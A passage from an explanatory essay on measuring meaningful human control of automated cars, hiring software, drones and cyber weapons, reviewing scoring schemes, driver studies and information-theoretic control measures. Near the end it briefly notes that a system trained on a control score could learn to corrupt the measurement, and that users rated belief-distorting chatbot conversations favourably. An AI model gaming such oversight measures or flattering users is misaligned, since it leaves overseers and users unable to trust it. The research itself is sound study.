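Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of Delft engineers, designers and philosophers, proposed four properties meant to help designers put the two conditions into practice. They illustrated the properties with automated cars and hiring software. In the hiring example, applicants record answers to set questions, and the software scores their facial expressions, word choice and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on interviews with current employees and those employees' performance reviews. The employer sets a pass mark, but neither the employer nor the applicants get an explanation of the scores.

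- **A moral operational design domain.** Carmakers already specify the roads and conditions in which an automated car is designed to work. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues add what the system ought to do to what it can do. A hammer can injure someone, but people ought to use it for nails. The employer would have to consider which uses of the software are acceptable, and might conclude that none are.
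- **Compatible representations.** The people and the software need compatible models of the task, the surroundings and each other's limits. A crash becomes more likely if the driver expects the car to steer while the car's software is set to leave the steering to the driver. In hiring, the employer and the applicants may understand "teamwork" differently, and the software may measure something else again.
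- **Ability and authority.** Nobody should have more responsibility than authority, or more authority than ability. A manager who has the final say but simply signs off the software's recommendations has authority without real control.
- **Explicit links to human decisions.** Anyone who makes a morally important decision about the system must be aware of their responsibility at the time. Investigators must also be able to start from an outcome and readily find the decisions that led to it, so the organisation has to log those decisions.

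Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues say that each of the four properties comes in degrees and that improving any of them gives people more meaningful control, but that a system completely lacking one of them is not under meaningful human control. So improving one property can increase control only if the other three are already present to some extent. For example, if nobody has the authority to overrule the hiring software, better logs won't give anyone control over it.

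They call all four properties necessary from a design perspective, but acknowledge that the explicit links may demand more than the original tracing condition did. An engineer in a small workshop could understand a machine thoroughly and accept responsibility for it without keeping a log, so the machine would meet the tracing condition but lack the fourth property. The logs are probably better understood as a way for outsiders to check that someone meets the condition.

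They leave the question of how much of each property is enough to "a thorough qualitative and situated analysis". That is reasonable in a guide for designers, but an employer who wants to know whether the software is acceptable gets a list of things to improve and no threshold to judge it against. Three years after the journal version of their work appeared, *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) still reported no universal consensus on how to apply meaningful human control.

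### Scoring an automated car

Another Delft project, which ran from 2017 to 2021, did produce scores. Its "evaluation cascade" rates how well a car and the people around it meet the tracing condition. An assessor gives each person who might be in control a mark from 0 to 5 on four aspects and keeps the highest mark for each aspect. The assessor then works down the list, carrying forward the lowest mark so far. Santoni de Sio and colleagues report the marks for a car that either a person or software can drive:

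| Aspect | Highest mark | Mark carried forward |
|---|---|---|
| Someone or something exerts operational control | 5 | 5 |
| A human is involved | 4 | 4 |
| Someone can understand and use the system | 2 | 2 |
| Someone can understand their moral responsibility for it | 2 | 2 |

The car scores 2 out of 5, its lowest mark on any aspect. Adding the marks would have given a respectable-looking 13 out of 20 and obscured the low mark. Using the lowest mark also suits subjective ratings like these, because nobody has shown that the step from 1 to 2 is as large as the step from 4 to 5. An average assumes equal steps, whereas taking the lowest mark assumes only that a 2 on one aspect is worse than a 4 on another.

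But the order of the calculation creates a difficulty. The highest marks for understanding the system and for understanding one's responsibility can come from different people, as with the programmers who knew a weapon's limits and the commanders who accepted responsibility for using it. With invented marks, that case looks like this:

| | Understands the system | Understands their responsibility | Lower of the two |
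|---|---|---|---|
| Programmer | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Commander | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Highest mark | 5 | 5 | 1 |

If the other two aspects also get full marks, the cascade gives this weapon 5 out of 5, even though it fails the tracing condition. To fix this, the assessor should first find the lower of the two marks for each person and then take the highest of these, which here is 1.

Santoni de Sio and colleagues also describe a mathematical model that Simeon Calvert and Giulio Mecacci published in 2020. Calvert and Mecacci listed the components of the vehicle, the driver, the infrastructure and the environment, and mapped the connections through which tracking and tracing could work. They used research on behaviour, cognition and engineering to write equations for some of those connections. They applied the model to a highly automated car that gradually learns to overtake a cyclist on a city street,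 with the goals of safety and a timely arrival.

The model shows that engineers can optimise a car for reasons they have already chosen, but it helps much less with choosing them. Calvert and Mecacci had to make assumptions where there was too little evidence for general equations, for example about the influence of moral responsibility or how drivers learn. They left some connections out of the equations, including the changing influence of society's values on how much risk is acceptable. This is a large omission because the acceptable risk determines how closely the car may pass the cyclist.

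Santoni de Sio and colleagues accept that ideas such as responsibility will always be partly qualitative, and that their project relied mostly on desk research and simulations. They also say that the theory cannot determine how much control a person needs before others can fairly hold them responsible. A car that scores 2 out of 5 has clearly done badly, but the theory provides no way to tell whether 3 would be enough.

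### Adding scores or taking the lowest

Nayak, Malik and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms*, combine their marks by adding them. Their score is for cyber weapons that choose their own targets and actions once a state has authorised them. An assessor marks five components from 0 to 1, and each has a weight:

| Component | Weight | What earns full marks |
|---|---|---|
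| Understand | 0.25 | Documents describe the system's behaviour in all the conditions it is meant for |
| Predict | 0.25 | The state can list the possible targets in advance |
| Override | 0.30 | A designated operator can abort at any time |
| Time | 0.10 | Hours or more pass between an action becoming visible and becoming irreversible |
| Audit | 0.10 | Logs of every action survive, and a body outside the unit can review them |

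The score is the weighted sum:

M = 0.25U + 0.25P + 0.30O + 0.10T + 0.10A

Sahoo (2026), in *The Controllability Trap*, instead scores military AI agents by the lowest of six measures, on the principle that "control quality equals its weakest dimension". A system with full marks for everything except override, where it gets zero, scores 0.70 by the weighted sum but 0 by the lowest measure.

If each component is necessary, the weighted sum gives the wrong answer, because it lets good records and accurate predictions make up for a failure in another component. Nayak and colleagues noticed a version of this problem. They calculated one of their pass marks, 0.875, from an imaginary borderline system that scores 0.85 on four components and about 0.93 on override. A system with full marks elsewhere and only 0.60 for override scores 0.88 and passes. They therefore require assessors to check each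 component separately as well as the total.

Taking the lowest mark avoids this but is a poor guide for engineers. A system that scores 0.2 on override and 1 on everything else gets 0.2, and so does a system that scores 0.2 on all five components. An engineer who greatly improved everything except override in the second system would see no change in its score. Multiplying the marks would reward every improvement and still give zero whenever one mark was zero. But a system that scored 0.9 on all five components would get only 0.59, and adding a sixth component could never raise the result.

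Using the lowest of the five marks as the overall score also depends on listing the right conditions. Neither tracking nor tracing requires an override. A commander who fires a shell into a small, empty area can't call it back but may still have responsible control over it, and this method would score the commander as having no control. A better method would set a separate pass mark for each necessary condition and use a weighted sum, if at all, only to rank the systems that pass.

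The source of the weights would still be a problem. Nayak and colleagues call theirs illustrative. They gave override the most weight because the AI Act and Red Cross guidance both stress the ability to stop a system, and they found no published study that had asked people how to weight these components. To test how much the choice mattered for their pass mark, they varied the weight on override from 0.15 to 0.45 and adjusted the others to match. If a system scores zero on override and full marks on everything else, that change lowers the same system's total score from 0.85 to 0.55.

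A survey of experts could make the weights less arbitrary, but it could not justify using them for a necessary condition. Weights set how much of one component makes up for the loss of another, and no amount makes up for falling below the minimum for a necessary condition.

### Testing what a system tracks

Whichever method an assessor chooses, it needs a number for tracking, and past results can't supply a reliable one. The classifier that says "wolf" whenever it detects snow shows why. Suppose, with invented figures, that photographers took 90% of the wolf pictures and 10% of the husky pictures in snow. The classifier correctly says "wolf" for 90% of the wolves, which is its hit rate, and wrongly says "wolf" for 10% of the huskies, which is its false-alarm rate. Subtracting the second from the first gives

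0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8

On this measure, a perfect classifier scores 1 and one that guesses at random scores 0, so 0.8 looks like fairly good tracking.

Now suppose a researcher edits the photographs, tossing a coin to decide whether each animal stands in snow. Half the wolves and half the huskies are now in snow, so the classifier labels half of each "wolf", and its score is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0. Because the classifier responds only to the snow, the score would be 0 for any proportion of snow that was the same for both animals.

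Setting the snow at random can also reveal partial tracking:

| What the classifier responds to | Score on the original photographs | Score with snow set at random |
|---|---|---|
| Snow only | 0.8 | 0 |
| The animal in half of cases, chosen at random, and otherwise snow | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| The animal only | 1 | 1 |

The three classifiers look similar on the original photographs but clearly different on the edited ones, because the researcher has changed the background independently of the animal. This is close to what Nozick's conditionals require.

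A military could test the radar drone in the same way, using a simulator that places children beside the radar in a randomly chosen half of the runs. If the drone dived in 95% of the runs without children and 5% of those with them, it would score 0.9 for responding to children. Changing the colour of a nearby roof should make no difference, so the drone should score 0 for responding to it. The military could also leave the scene unchanged and send news of a ceasefire in half of the runs, to test whether the drone follows a reason that its sensors can't detect.

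The military would need to report a separate score for each reason, because an average could hide a drone's failure to respond to hospitals if it responded to everything else. It would also have to say which situations it had sampled, because engineers could get an excellent score by testing the drone only over empty fields. That test would be fair if commanders used the drone only there. Specifying a moral operational design domain in advance would make it harder to choose the easy situations afterwards.

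Calvert's framework represents tracing as a chain of control running from people to the machine, and he considers tracking "more difficult to capture" in it. The reasons a system should follow come from many people, and someone has to define and validate them for each system, which a simulator can't do. Once people have agreed on the reasons, engineers can measure fairly directly how well the system follows them. Tracing becomes difficult at a later step, because it is easier to find the responsible person on a chart than to test what that person understands.

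### Why tracing resists the same test

Experiments can test part of the tracing condition. An examiner could show a commander simulated situations in which the surroundings vary at random, ask what the drone will do in each, and compare the answers with what it does. A commander who always predicted success might do well on ordinary missions but badly in these simulations. Researchers have also studied the knowledge and attention of drivers and operators. However, the tracing condition requires more than accurate predictions.

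It also covers people who don't understand a system but are in a position to. For example, a general may never have opened the drone's manual. An examiner could give him two days to study it and then test him. A good result would show what he can learn when he expects a test, but not whether he had a fair chance to learn it before the launch.

Tracing is about what particular people knew, or could have known, when the manufacturer wrote the manual and the army trained its staff. Investigators have to reconstruct this from documents and interviews, because those events can't be repeated the way engineers can run the same software many times in different surroundings.

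The moral part of the condition is harder still to test. An examiner can't change whether it is fair to blame a commander while leaving everything else the same, as a researcher can add snow to a photograph without changing the wolf, because fair blame depends on the commander's role, knowledge and options. The examiner could tell a random half of the commanders that they will have to answer for the drone, then ask whether they feel responsible, but this would measure how far they believe the examiner rather than whether anyone could fairly blame them.

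Records are easier to test. An auditor could pick 100 of the hiring software's decisions at random and look for the human choices behind each one. If the auditor found them in 95 cases, the organisation would have a useful measure of how well it keeps the links that Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues want. But a log may show only that a manager approved the pass mark, not that she understood its effects. The "understand" component of Nayak and colleagues' score has a similar weakness, because a weapon can get full marks for thorough documents that no commander has read.

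A score for tracing is therefore more convincing when it is low. If nobody involved could have predicted what the drone would do near a school, nobody met the condition. But a programmer who can predict it perfectly may still not meet the condition, because she may think that someone else is responsible for what happens there.

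## What studies of drivers and operators have measured

Asking people whether they feel responsible for a machine is easier than testing whether anyone could fairly blame them. Researchers at Delft have asked drivers this question in a simulator and in interviews with Tesla users. Two engineers in Tel Aviv compared how much people said they had contributed with how much they actually had.

### Two ways to share a steering wheel

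*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (May 2026) reports an experiment in which 24 people wearing virtual-reality headsets drove a simulated car along a country road. The car kept to 50 km/h and the drivers had no pedals, so they could only steer. On each run of about 1.4 kilometres, they had to overtake nine slower vehicles by moving into the oncoming lane.

Software also steered, in one of two ways. Under haptic shared control, the driver and the software turned the wheel at the same time, and the driver felt the software's steering as a push. Under traded control, only one of them steered at a time. The software stopped steering when the driver pushed the wheel hard enough, and gradually took over again once the driver had stopped pushing for more than a second. Cars on the road differ in a similar way. Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues (2025), in *Design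 intent gets lost in translation*, reported that Ford's and Nissan's lane-centring stayed on while the driver steered within the lane, whereas Tesla's and General Motors' did not.

Each driver made one run without automation and four with each kind of steering. On every automated run, the software at some point steered towards a motorcyclist without an alarm, as if it had failed to detect the rider. The driver had to intervene to avoid a crash. The researchers had warned the drivers that the software might cause collisions. After each run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". At the end, they answered open questions in writing.

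Drivers rated shared control higher than traded control for having sufficient control, understanding the car and working together with it. They also felt safer with shared control and trusted it more. Ratings did not differ clearly on whether the car understood the driver or how responsible the driver felt. The researchers had made no predictions about these comparisons and did not correct for how many they ran, so another experiment is needed to confirm the preference for shared control. The drivers' written answers were consistent with this preference, however. Some found the forces under traded control more intrusive, and several disliked having to readjust after an abrupt change of control.

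The researchers predicted eight differences in behaviour, and four of the predictions held. Drivers under shared control reacted sooner to the failures, used a lower peak force, intervened more often and kept a longer time to collision than drivers under traded control. These differences may come partly from how the researchers defined their measures. A response began when the driver's push opposed the software's under shared control, but when the driver took over under traded control. The researchers also counted interventions differently.

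### What went with the feeling of control

The study also tested 15 predictions about how the ratings would vary with the drivers' behaviour. Only one held. The more the driver and the software pushed the wheel against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Contrary to another prediction, drivers reported more control on runs where they reacted later to the failure. The other 13 tests found no clear relationship.

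With 15 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, chance alone would produce at least one false positive slightly more than half the time. A common correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which lowers it to about 0.3% here. The result about opposing forces passes (p = 0.001), but the one about late reactions doesn't (p = 0.014). The researchers suggested that a driver who reacts late has to turn the wheel further and may therefore feel more in control. That is plausible, but the result may be due to chance.

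Drivers could have felt understood even though the software followed a path that the researchers had recorded in advance, whatever the driver wanted. A driver who happened to want the same path would have met little resistance and might have given the car a high rating. The classifier that labelled animals by the snow behind them failed in the same way. The researchers concluded that designers might make drivers feel understood just by tuning the forces on the wheel, so a high rating is poor evidence that a car meets the tracking condition.

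Drivers felt fairly responsible under both kinds of steering. They wrote that they felt more responsible while overtaking or when they distrusted the software, and less responsible on quiet, straight stretches. Some also felt less responsible when their hands were off the wheel or when the wheel forced them into a move. In a proposition accompanying his doctoral dissertation, *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles*, Suryana (2026), one of the study's two lead authors, made the stronger claim that operators keep feeling responsible only if they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous.

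If he is right, the safer a car seems, the less responsible its driver will feel, even though the driver's legal position is the same. The simulator study can't show whether he is right, because every automated run included a near-collision. Its researchers thought that telling drivers about their responsibility beforehand had been enough to keep the ratings high, but the danger could also have done so. An experiment could separate the two explanations by giving everyone the same instructions and leaving the near-collision out of half the runs.

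The 24 drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from Delft's student and research community. Nobody could get hurt. The researchers deliberately built simple versions of both kinds of steering, without the warnings a real car might give. They presented the results as a trial of their method, not as general findings about drivers.

### What Tesla users reported

An earlier study, *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2024), reanalysed 99 of 103 interviews with people who had used Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta on real roads. This test software steers, brakes and changes lanes while the driver supervises. A program searched the transcripts for passages in which words for a driving task, such as "brake", appeared near words for safety or trust. The researchers then judged from each passage whether the car had done what the driver had reason to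 want.

Adding up their counts gives the following totals:

| Driving task | Remarks where the car followed the driver's reasons | Remarks where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping in lane | 20 | 3 |
| Changing lane | 13 | 9 |
| Braking | 28 | 35 |
| Accelerating | 3 | 14 |

The car did best at the most routine task and worst at tasks that depend on other people's behaviour. One driver complained that it would slam on the brakes when it detected a pedestrian on a crosswalk. Another said it crept into a highway it was waiting to join, and a third felt most unsafe when it failed to match the speed of traffic while merging.

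These numbers count remarks, so they don't measure how often the cars failed on the road. A driver may mention only the one time the car didn't brake properly, even if it did so a thousand other times. The program may also have counted some remarks twice, because it treated "comfort" as a word for both safety and trust.

All 37 remarks about feeling unsafe concerned occasions when the car had not followed the driver's reasons. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers used the same passage to judge whether the driver felt unsafe and whether the car had followed his reasons, and a driver who says the car frightened him is close to saying that it did something he didn't want.

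The 13 remarks from drivers who felt safe although the car had not followed their reasons are more informative. Some felt safe because they could easily take over. One kept a foot on the accelerator to override sudden braking. Others thought the car knew better. One described it moving into a lane that didn't look faster but was faster ten seconds later. The researchers counted this as a failure to follow the driver's reasons, but if the driver wanted to get ahead, the car had followed that more distal reason better than the driver would have.

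The 2024 paper covered only tracking. A follow-up, *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems* (Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues, 2025), used the same interviews to examine tracing as well. It found that responsibility was harder to assign clearly when drivers followed the safety rules inconsistently. Responsibility also varied with drivers' confidence and with whether they used the Beta software or Tesla's standard Autopilot.

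Tesla had told Beta users they were responsible for staying alert and that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". But Suryana and colleagues cited earlier research in which some Autopilot users watched the road as passengers would, or fell asleep. Like the operator in Tempe, these drivers met the tracing condition only under its weaker interpretation.

The follow-up used the same interviews as the 2024 paper, so it does not independently confirm that paper's findings. The researchers recruited drivers mostly through online Tesla groups, and Tesla admitted drivers to the Beta partly on their safety scores, so the interviewees were probably more enthusiastic and more careful than most owners. Tesla has changed its software since then, so the counts are weak evidence of how its cars drive now.

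### A person's share in the outcome

An interview can't show how much difference a driver made. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, proposed a way to calculate it, using the same mathematics as empowerment. Suppose an automated aid gives a signal Y and a person then chooses an action X. The person's share of causal responsibility is

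Resp = H(X|Y) / H(X)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once the aid's signal is known. The share is 0 if the signal determines the person's action and 1 if it makes no difference. In the general version, X is what the whole system does, and Y includes everything the automated part has sensed, worked out and selected.

For example, an inspector checks 100 items with an aid that shows a red light for a suspected defect and a green one otherwise:

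| Aid's signal | Items she rejects | Items she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 45 | 5 |
| Green | 5 | 45 |

She rejects half of the items, so H(X) is 1 bit. After either signal, she follows the aid 90% of the time, which leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty. Her share is therefore 0.47. It would be 0 if she always followed the aid and 1 if she rejected 25 of the red items and 25 of the green ones.

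The share is not the proportion of items she decided for herself, since she overruled the aid on only 10 of the 100. It also doesn't measure whether she decided well, because someone who tossed a coin for each item would get 100% and someone who did the opposite of every signal would get 0%. The formula would give zero divided by zero for an inspector who accepted everything.

The formula attributes to the person whatever the aid's signal doesn't explain. In the faulty two-way switch, the same 0.47 bits of unexplained uncertainty counted as lost control, because it came from the machine. Douer and Meyer's model avoids attributing the machine's noise to the person by assuming that nothing inside the system adds any, which would be hard to guarantee in practice.

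Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simplified weapon that identifies targets and leaves the final decision to an operator. They assumed that the operator had independent information, shared the designers' priorities and made the best possible use of the weapon's advice. They compared the weapon and the operator on sensitivity, a standard measure of how well each can tell targets from other objects. The operator's share fell below 20% when the weapon's sensitivity was more than twice the operator's, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as high.

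Whether the operator had to approve an attack or could only veto it made no difference in the model, because the model left out time. Time matters a great deal to a C-RAM operator with half a second to object. The result still supports the worry that a human in the loop may add very little, and Douer and Meyer concluded that simply demanding one can be "misleading and futile".

### Inspectors who trusted themselves too much

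In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, Douer and Meyer (2019) tested whether people behave as the model predicts. Sixty students at Tel Aviv University acted as factory inspectors, deciding which rectangles on a screen were defective. They knew that defective ones tended to be longer. An aid showed a red or green square for each rectangle. The students gained one point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting a good item and two for accepting a defective one.

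The researchers adjusted how much the lengths of good and defective items overlapped, so that half of the students could get about 69% right working alone with the best cut-off length, and the other half about 87%. Each student judged 100 items with a weak aid, right 69% of the time, and 100 with a strong one, right 87% of the time. The students then rated their own contribution on a scale from 1 to 7.

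| Student's ability | Aid | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Weak | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Weak | Strong | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| Strong | Weak | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| Strong | Strong | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The predictions were within 13 percentage points in three of the four cases. The exception was weak students with a strong aid, whose share was nearly four times the prediction. In a case as evenly balanced as the inspector's, a share of 12% means overruling the aid on about one item in 60, while 46% means about one in ten. These students overruled the aid so often that they would have done better by always following it.

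A second experiment, with 30 students who all had the harder task, found almost the same thing, with a measured share of 43% against a predicted 12%. It also included an aid that was just as good at telling the items apart but was set to avoid missing defects. This aid caught 99.6% of the defective items and flagged 65% of the good ones. With it, the students' share rose to 85%, against a predicted 73%. A person can therefore contribute a lot even beside a more capable machine, if the designers' priorities differ from the person's.

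### Catching the machine's mistakes

The students' mistake was the opposite of the automation bias that worried Sharkey. The average cut-offs they used in the second experiment, with the strong aid that shared their priorities, imply roughly the following results for every 1,000 items:

| | Students | Best possible use of the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Aid's errors that the person corrects, out of 130 | 40 | 10 |
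| Aid's correct signals that the person wrongly overrules, out of 870 | 58 | 6 |

The students corrected four times as many errors as an ideal inspector would have, but they introduced more errors than they removed. A manager who judged them by how many errors they caught would have rewarded them for making the results worse. Even the ideal inspector would miss about 120 of the 130 errors, because someone with weak information can rarely tell when a strong aid is wrong. Such a person would need better information, or information that the aid lacks, and asking them to try harder would not help.

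This doesn't show that automation bias is rare. The students saw whether they were right after every item, had up to 30 seconds to look at each one and had nothing else to do. An operator who is busy and seldom learns the outcome might well defer to the computer. Douer and Meyer acknowledged that people can rely on automation too much or too little, and that their model does not predict changes caused by learning or fatigue.

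Such experiments are hard to repeat with real operators. *Operator Responsibility for Outcomes* (2019) notes that many organisations have too few people in a given role for a systematic survey. The paper was a proof of concept that applied the measure to a simple automated system with one type of failure.

Researchers have also tried to measure control in teams of people and robots. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, Verhagen and colleagues used a computer game about firefighting. They combined the players' own reports with records of their interactions with the robots, because the researchers thought that reports alone could not establish whether people had control. They measured the tracing condition but not tracking. Players chose from a limited set of separate actions, so the game was much simpler than fighting a real fire or steering a car.

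### Feeling in control and having an effect

The students' average sense of their own contribution rose and fell with their average measured share, with a correlation of 0.94 across the six combinations of student and aid in the two experiments. But a high correlation does not show that the values themselves were close. The predicted and measured shares had an even higher correlation, 0.98, although they differed by 34 percentage points in one case.

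The students also seem to have judged their contribution mainly by how good they thought the aid was, and less by what they had done with it. This caused little trouble in a factory game, where constant feedback let them tell the good aid from the bad one. But someone who has heard that a weapon is unreliable, and has never seen it tested, might feel essential while contributing almost nothing.

The measures relate to different parts of meaningful human control. The force between driver and software relates to tracking, but only to whether the car does what the driver wants at that moment. Lucy's car would have scored badly on this measure when it swerved to avoid the wreck she couldn't see. The Tesla interviews have the same limitation, because the researchers considered only the driver's reasons.

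The drivers rated their own responsibility and how well they understood the car. These ratings relate to the two parts of the tracing condition, but they are only self-assessments.

Douer and Meyer's share doesn't measure tracking or tracing. They justified using it by assuming that meaningful human control requires a person to have some causal responsibility for the outcome. This assumption is reasonable for the whole group of people behind a system, but less so for the operator alone. An operator who understands a reliable aid, accepts responsibility for using it and follows its advice has a share near zero, while one who ignores the aid and decides by tossing a coin has a share of 100%.

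The measure is more useful as a warning against blaming the nearest person. If an operator's share is close to zero, investigators have good reason to look at the designers and commanders as well. Operators may not object to taking the blame, since the drivers in the simulator felt responsible under both kinds of steering. Douer and Meyer warned that operators who contributed very little to a harm can face unjustified legal liability and blame themselves for it.

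## Does capacity to influence amount to meaningful control?

A person who fires a weapon whenever a light comes on has 1 bit of empowerment each time, so capacity to influence can't be enough for meaningful control. It might still be necessary, as Douer and Meyer roughly assumed. Or empowerment might be the wrong measure of capacity, since it ignores what people want. In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved a relationship between empowerment and individual power, which measures how many goals a person could attain and how reliably.

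### Goal revelation

They connected the two through a third quantity, goal revelation, which is how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens. If G is the goal and ξ (xi) is the sequence of states that follows, then

Rev = I(G; ξ) = H(G) − H(G|ξ)

Suppose a person has one of four goals and the observer considers them equally likely, so the observer starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. If each goal always leads to a different result, seeing the result removes all of that uncertainty, and revelation is 2 bits. If the result is the same whatever the person wants, revelation is zero.

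Revelation can be low because people with different goals do the same thing. A commander who wants to spare a school and one who wants to save ammunition may both call off an attack, and nobody could tell from the drone's flight which goal the commander had. If a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, revelation can't exceed 1 bit. Revelation can also be low because people act differently but the results look alike, as when a noisy radio link loses their commands.

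### From attainable goals to empowerment

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues proved that four quantities always come in this order:

floor set by attainable goals ≤ goal revelation ≤ realised influence ≤ empowerment

The floor on revelation depends on how often an observer can guess the person's goal correctly. If people usually get what they pursue, and no outcome satisfies two goals at once, an observer who guesses that the person wanted whatever happened will usually be right. Fano's inequality then limits how much uncertainty about the goal can remain. If the observer is wrong with probability e and there are N equally likely goals, at most h(e) + e log₂(N − 1) bits remain, where h(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. With four goals, each attainable 90% of the time, at most about 0.63 of the original 2 bits remain, so revelation must be at least about 1.37 bits.

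Realised influence is the information that flows from a person's actions to later states, given how the person actually behaves. It has to respect the order of events, because actions can match states without influencing them, as when someone writes down the temperature every hour. Revelation can't exceed realised influence because a machine can learn what people want only from what they do. Any information about the goal in the outcome must therefore have come through their actions. The engineer James Massey proved the corresponding result in 1990 for channels whose sender can see what has already arrived.

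The last step holds because empowerment is the most information a person could send through any way of acting, including the way they actually act.

The two-way switch fails 10% of the time. If a person is equally likely to want it on or off and sets it accordingly, empowerment, realised influence and revelation are all about 0.53 bits. The floor is also about 0.53 bits if the exponent ζ is 1, which Ruiz-Serra and colleagues allow. If ζ is 2, the floor drops to about 0.30 bits, because it is calculated from a power score that penalises unreliable attainment.

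The proof covers only the floor calculated from individual power. Individual power itself isn't one of the four quantities, and for this switch, with ζ at 2, it was 0.70 bits, which is more than the empowerment. High attainment guarantees some revelation, and revelation guarantees some empowerment, but neither guarantee holds in reverse.

### Seven switches and four locked doors

To show that empowerment doesn't guarantee revelation, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described a person in a hall who wants to enter one of four rooms. There is also a board of seven switches that do nothing except change their own positions. A robot can either unlock the doors and freeze the switches, or free the switches and lock the doors. The person then has three steps.

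If the robot frees the switches, the person can flip any of the seven or do nothing at each of three steps. That gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. But a person trying to enter a room just tries a locked door, so the same thing happens whichever room they want. Revelation and the person's chance of reaching their goal are both zero.

If the robot unlocks the doors, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three steps, or stay in the hall. That is 13 possibilities, or 3.70 bits. The room they enter reveals their goal completely, so revelation is 2 bits, and they always get what they want. A robot that maximised empowerment would still lock the doors, because the locked hall offers 9 bits. With fifteen switches, it would offer 12.

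A defender of empowerment could count only the person's location and ignore the switches. The locked hall would then score zero and the open one 3.70 bits. This works, but the designer has to know that people want to enter rooms and don't care about switches. Empowerment seemed attractive partly because a designer could calculate it without knowing what anyone wants.

### Controls that do the opposite

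Revelation has its own weakness. In another of their examples, a person has two possible goals, and a machine delivers the right one 90% of the time and otherwise breaks down, revealing nothing about the goal. Revelation is therefore 0.9 bits. This is more than for the unreliable switch because a wrong setting misleads the observer and a visible breakdown doesn't.

Now suppose somebody swaps the connections, so that the machine delivers A to everyone who wants B, and B to everyone who wants A. An observer who knows about the swap learns exactly as much as before:

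| | Normal connections | Swapped connections |
|---|---|---|
| Goal revelation | 0.9 bits | 0.9 bits |
| Chance of attaining the goal | 90% | 0% |
| Floor set by attainable goals | 0.53 bits | 0 |

The example assumes that the person keeps acting as before, but someone who noticed the swap would start pressing the other button. The problem is more serious when people can't discover the swap or can't try again, as when a drone treats an abort command as permission to strike. In either case, a reward for revelation alone would not favor a machine that does what people ask over one that reliably does something else.

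Ruiz-Serra and colleagues disclose that the AI model Claude drafted the paper and carried out its derivations, and that they used other AI models to look for errors. This calls for some caution about a new paper, though both counterexamples are small enough to check by hand.

### How often the measures disagree

They also ran a simulation without either of these problems. It covered 1,000 environments with 50 states each. In each state, a person could choose among eight actions, which led to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a goal, so the person had no useless switches, and nobody had swapped the connections.

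In all 50,000 states, empowerment was at least as high as revelation, and revelation was at least as high as the floor, as expected. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the floor 0.274. The state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation in 57.8% of environments, and the state with the highest revelation also had the highest floor in 41.8%.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understated this agreement by comparing it to a coin flip, since two random choices among 50 states would match only 2% of the time. The state with the most revelation was, on average, at the 98th percentile for empowerment. A designer who used one measure in place of the other would therefore usually have lost little in these environments, although agreement fell as the number of actions and outcomes grew. The simulation can't show how often real machines resemble the locked hall,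 because its design ruled that out.

### Estimating revelation from logs

Nobody can read individual power from a log, because it depends on what would have happened if people had pursued other goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues therefore derived another floor for revelation, which an auditor can estimate from records of past runs and which allows one run to satisfy several goals. The auditor needs two numbers: p, how often a run satisfies the goal the person was pursuing, and K, how many of the N possible goals a run satisfies on average. A goal picked at random would be satisfied with probability q = K/N. Revelation is then at least

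p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

Suppose users of a service have 10 possible goals, succeed 80% of the time, and satisfy 1.5 of the goals per run on average. Then p is 0.8, q is 0.15, and revelation is at least 1.51 bits out of a possible 3.32. The formula tests whether success depends on the person's goal, much as the comparison of hit rates and false alarms did for the wolf classifier.

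It is also positive when people succeed less often than chance. A service that satisfied 1.5 goals per run but never the one the user wanted would still score about 0.23 bits. An auditor therefore has to check that p is greater than q before treating a positive score as a good result.

It is harder to find out what each person wanted and whether they got it. Approval ratings may be an unreliable guide. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, looking for those that could leave people with distorted beliefs, or with judgements and actions that didn't reflect their own values. In separate feedback data, users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for these effects. An auditor who counted each thumbs-up as an attained goal might overestimate how much control users had.

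Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend using the log-based floor only to monitor a system, never to train it, because a system rewarded for its score could learn to corrupt the measurement. The proofs also assume that everyone can see the full state of the world and that each person has one goal throughout a run, and both assumptions are more plausible for a ticket machine than for a battlefield.

### Goals and moral reasons

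Ruiz-Serra and colleagues did not set out to explain tracking or tracing, so comparing their measures with those conditions goes beyond what they proved.

Suppose a commander can send a drone to any of four sites, one of which is a school. If she can strike whichever she chooses, her individual power over the choice is 2 bits. If engineers make the drone refuse to strike the school, her power falls to log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. On Veluwenkamp's reading of the tracking condition, this change improves the drone, because it now responds to a normative reason that it didn't respond to before. Her power still falls, because the measure treats all goals alike.

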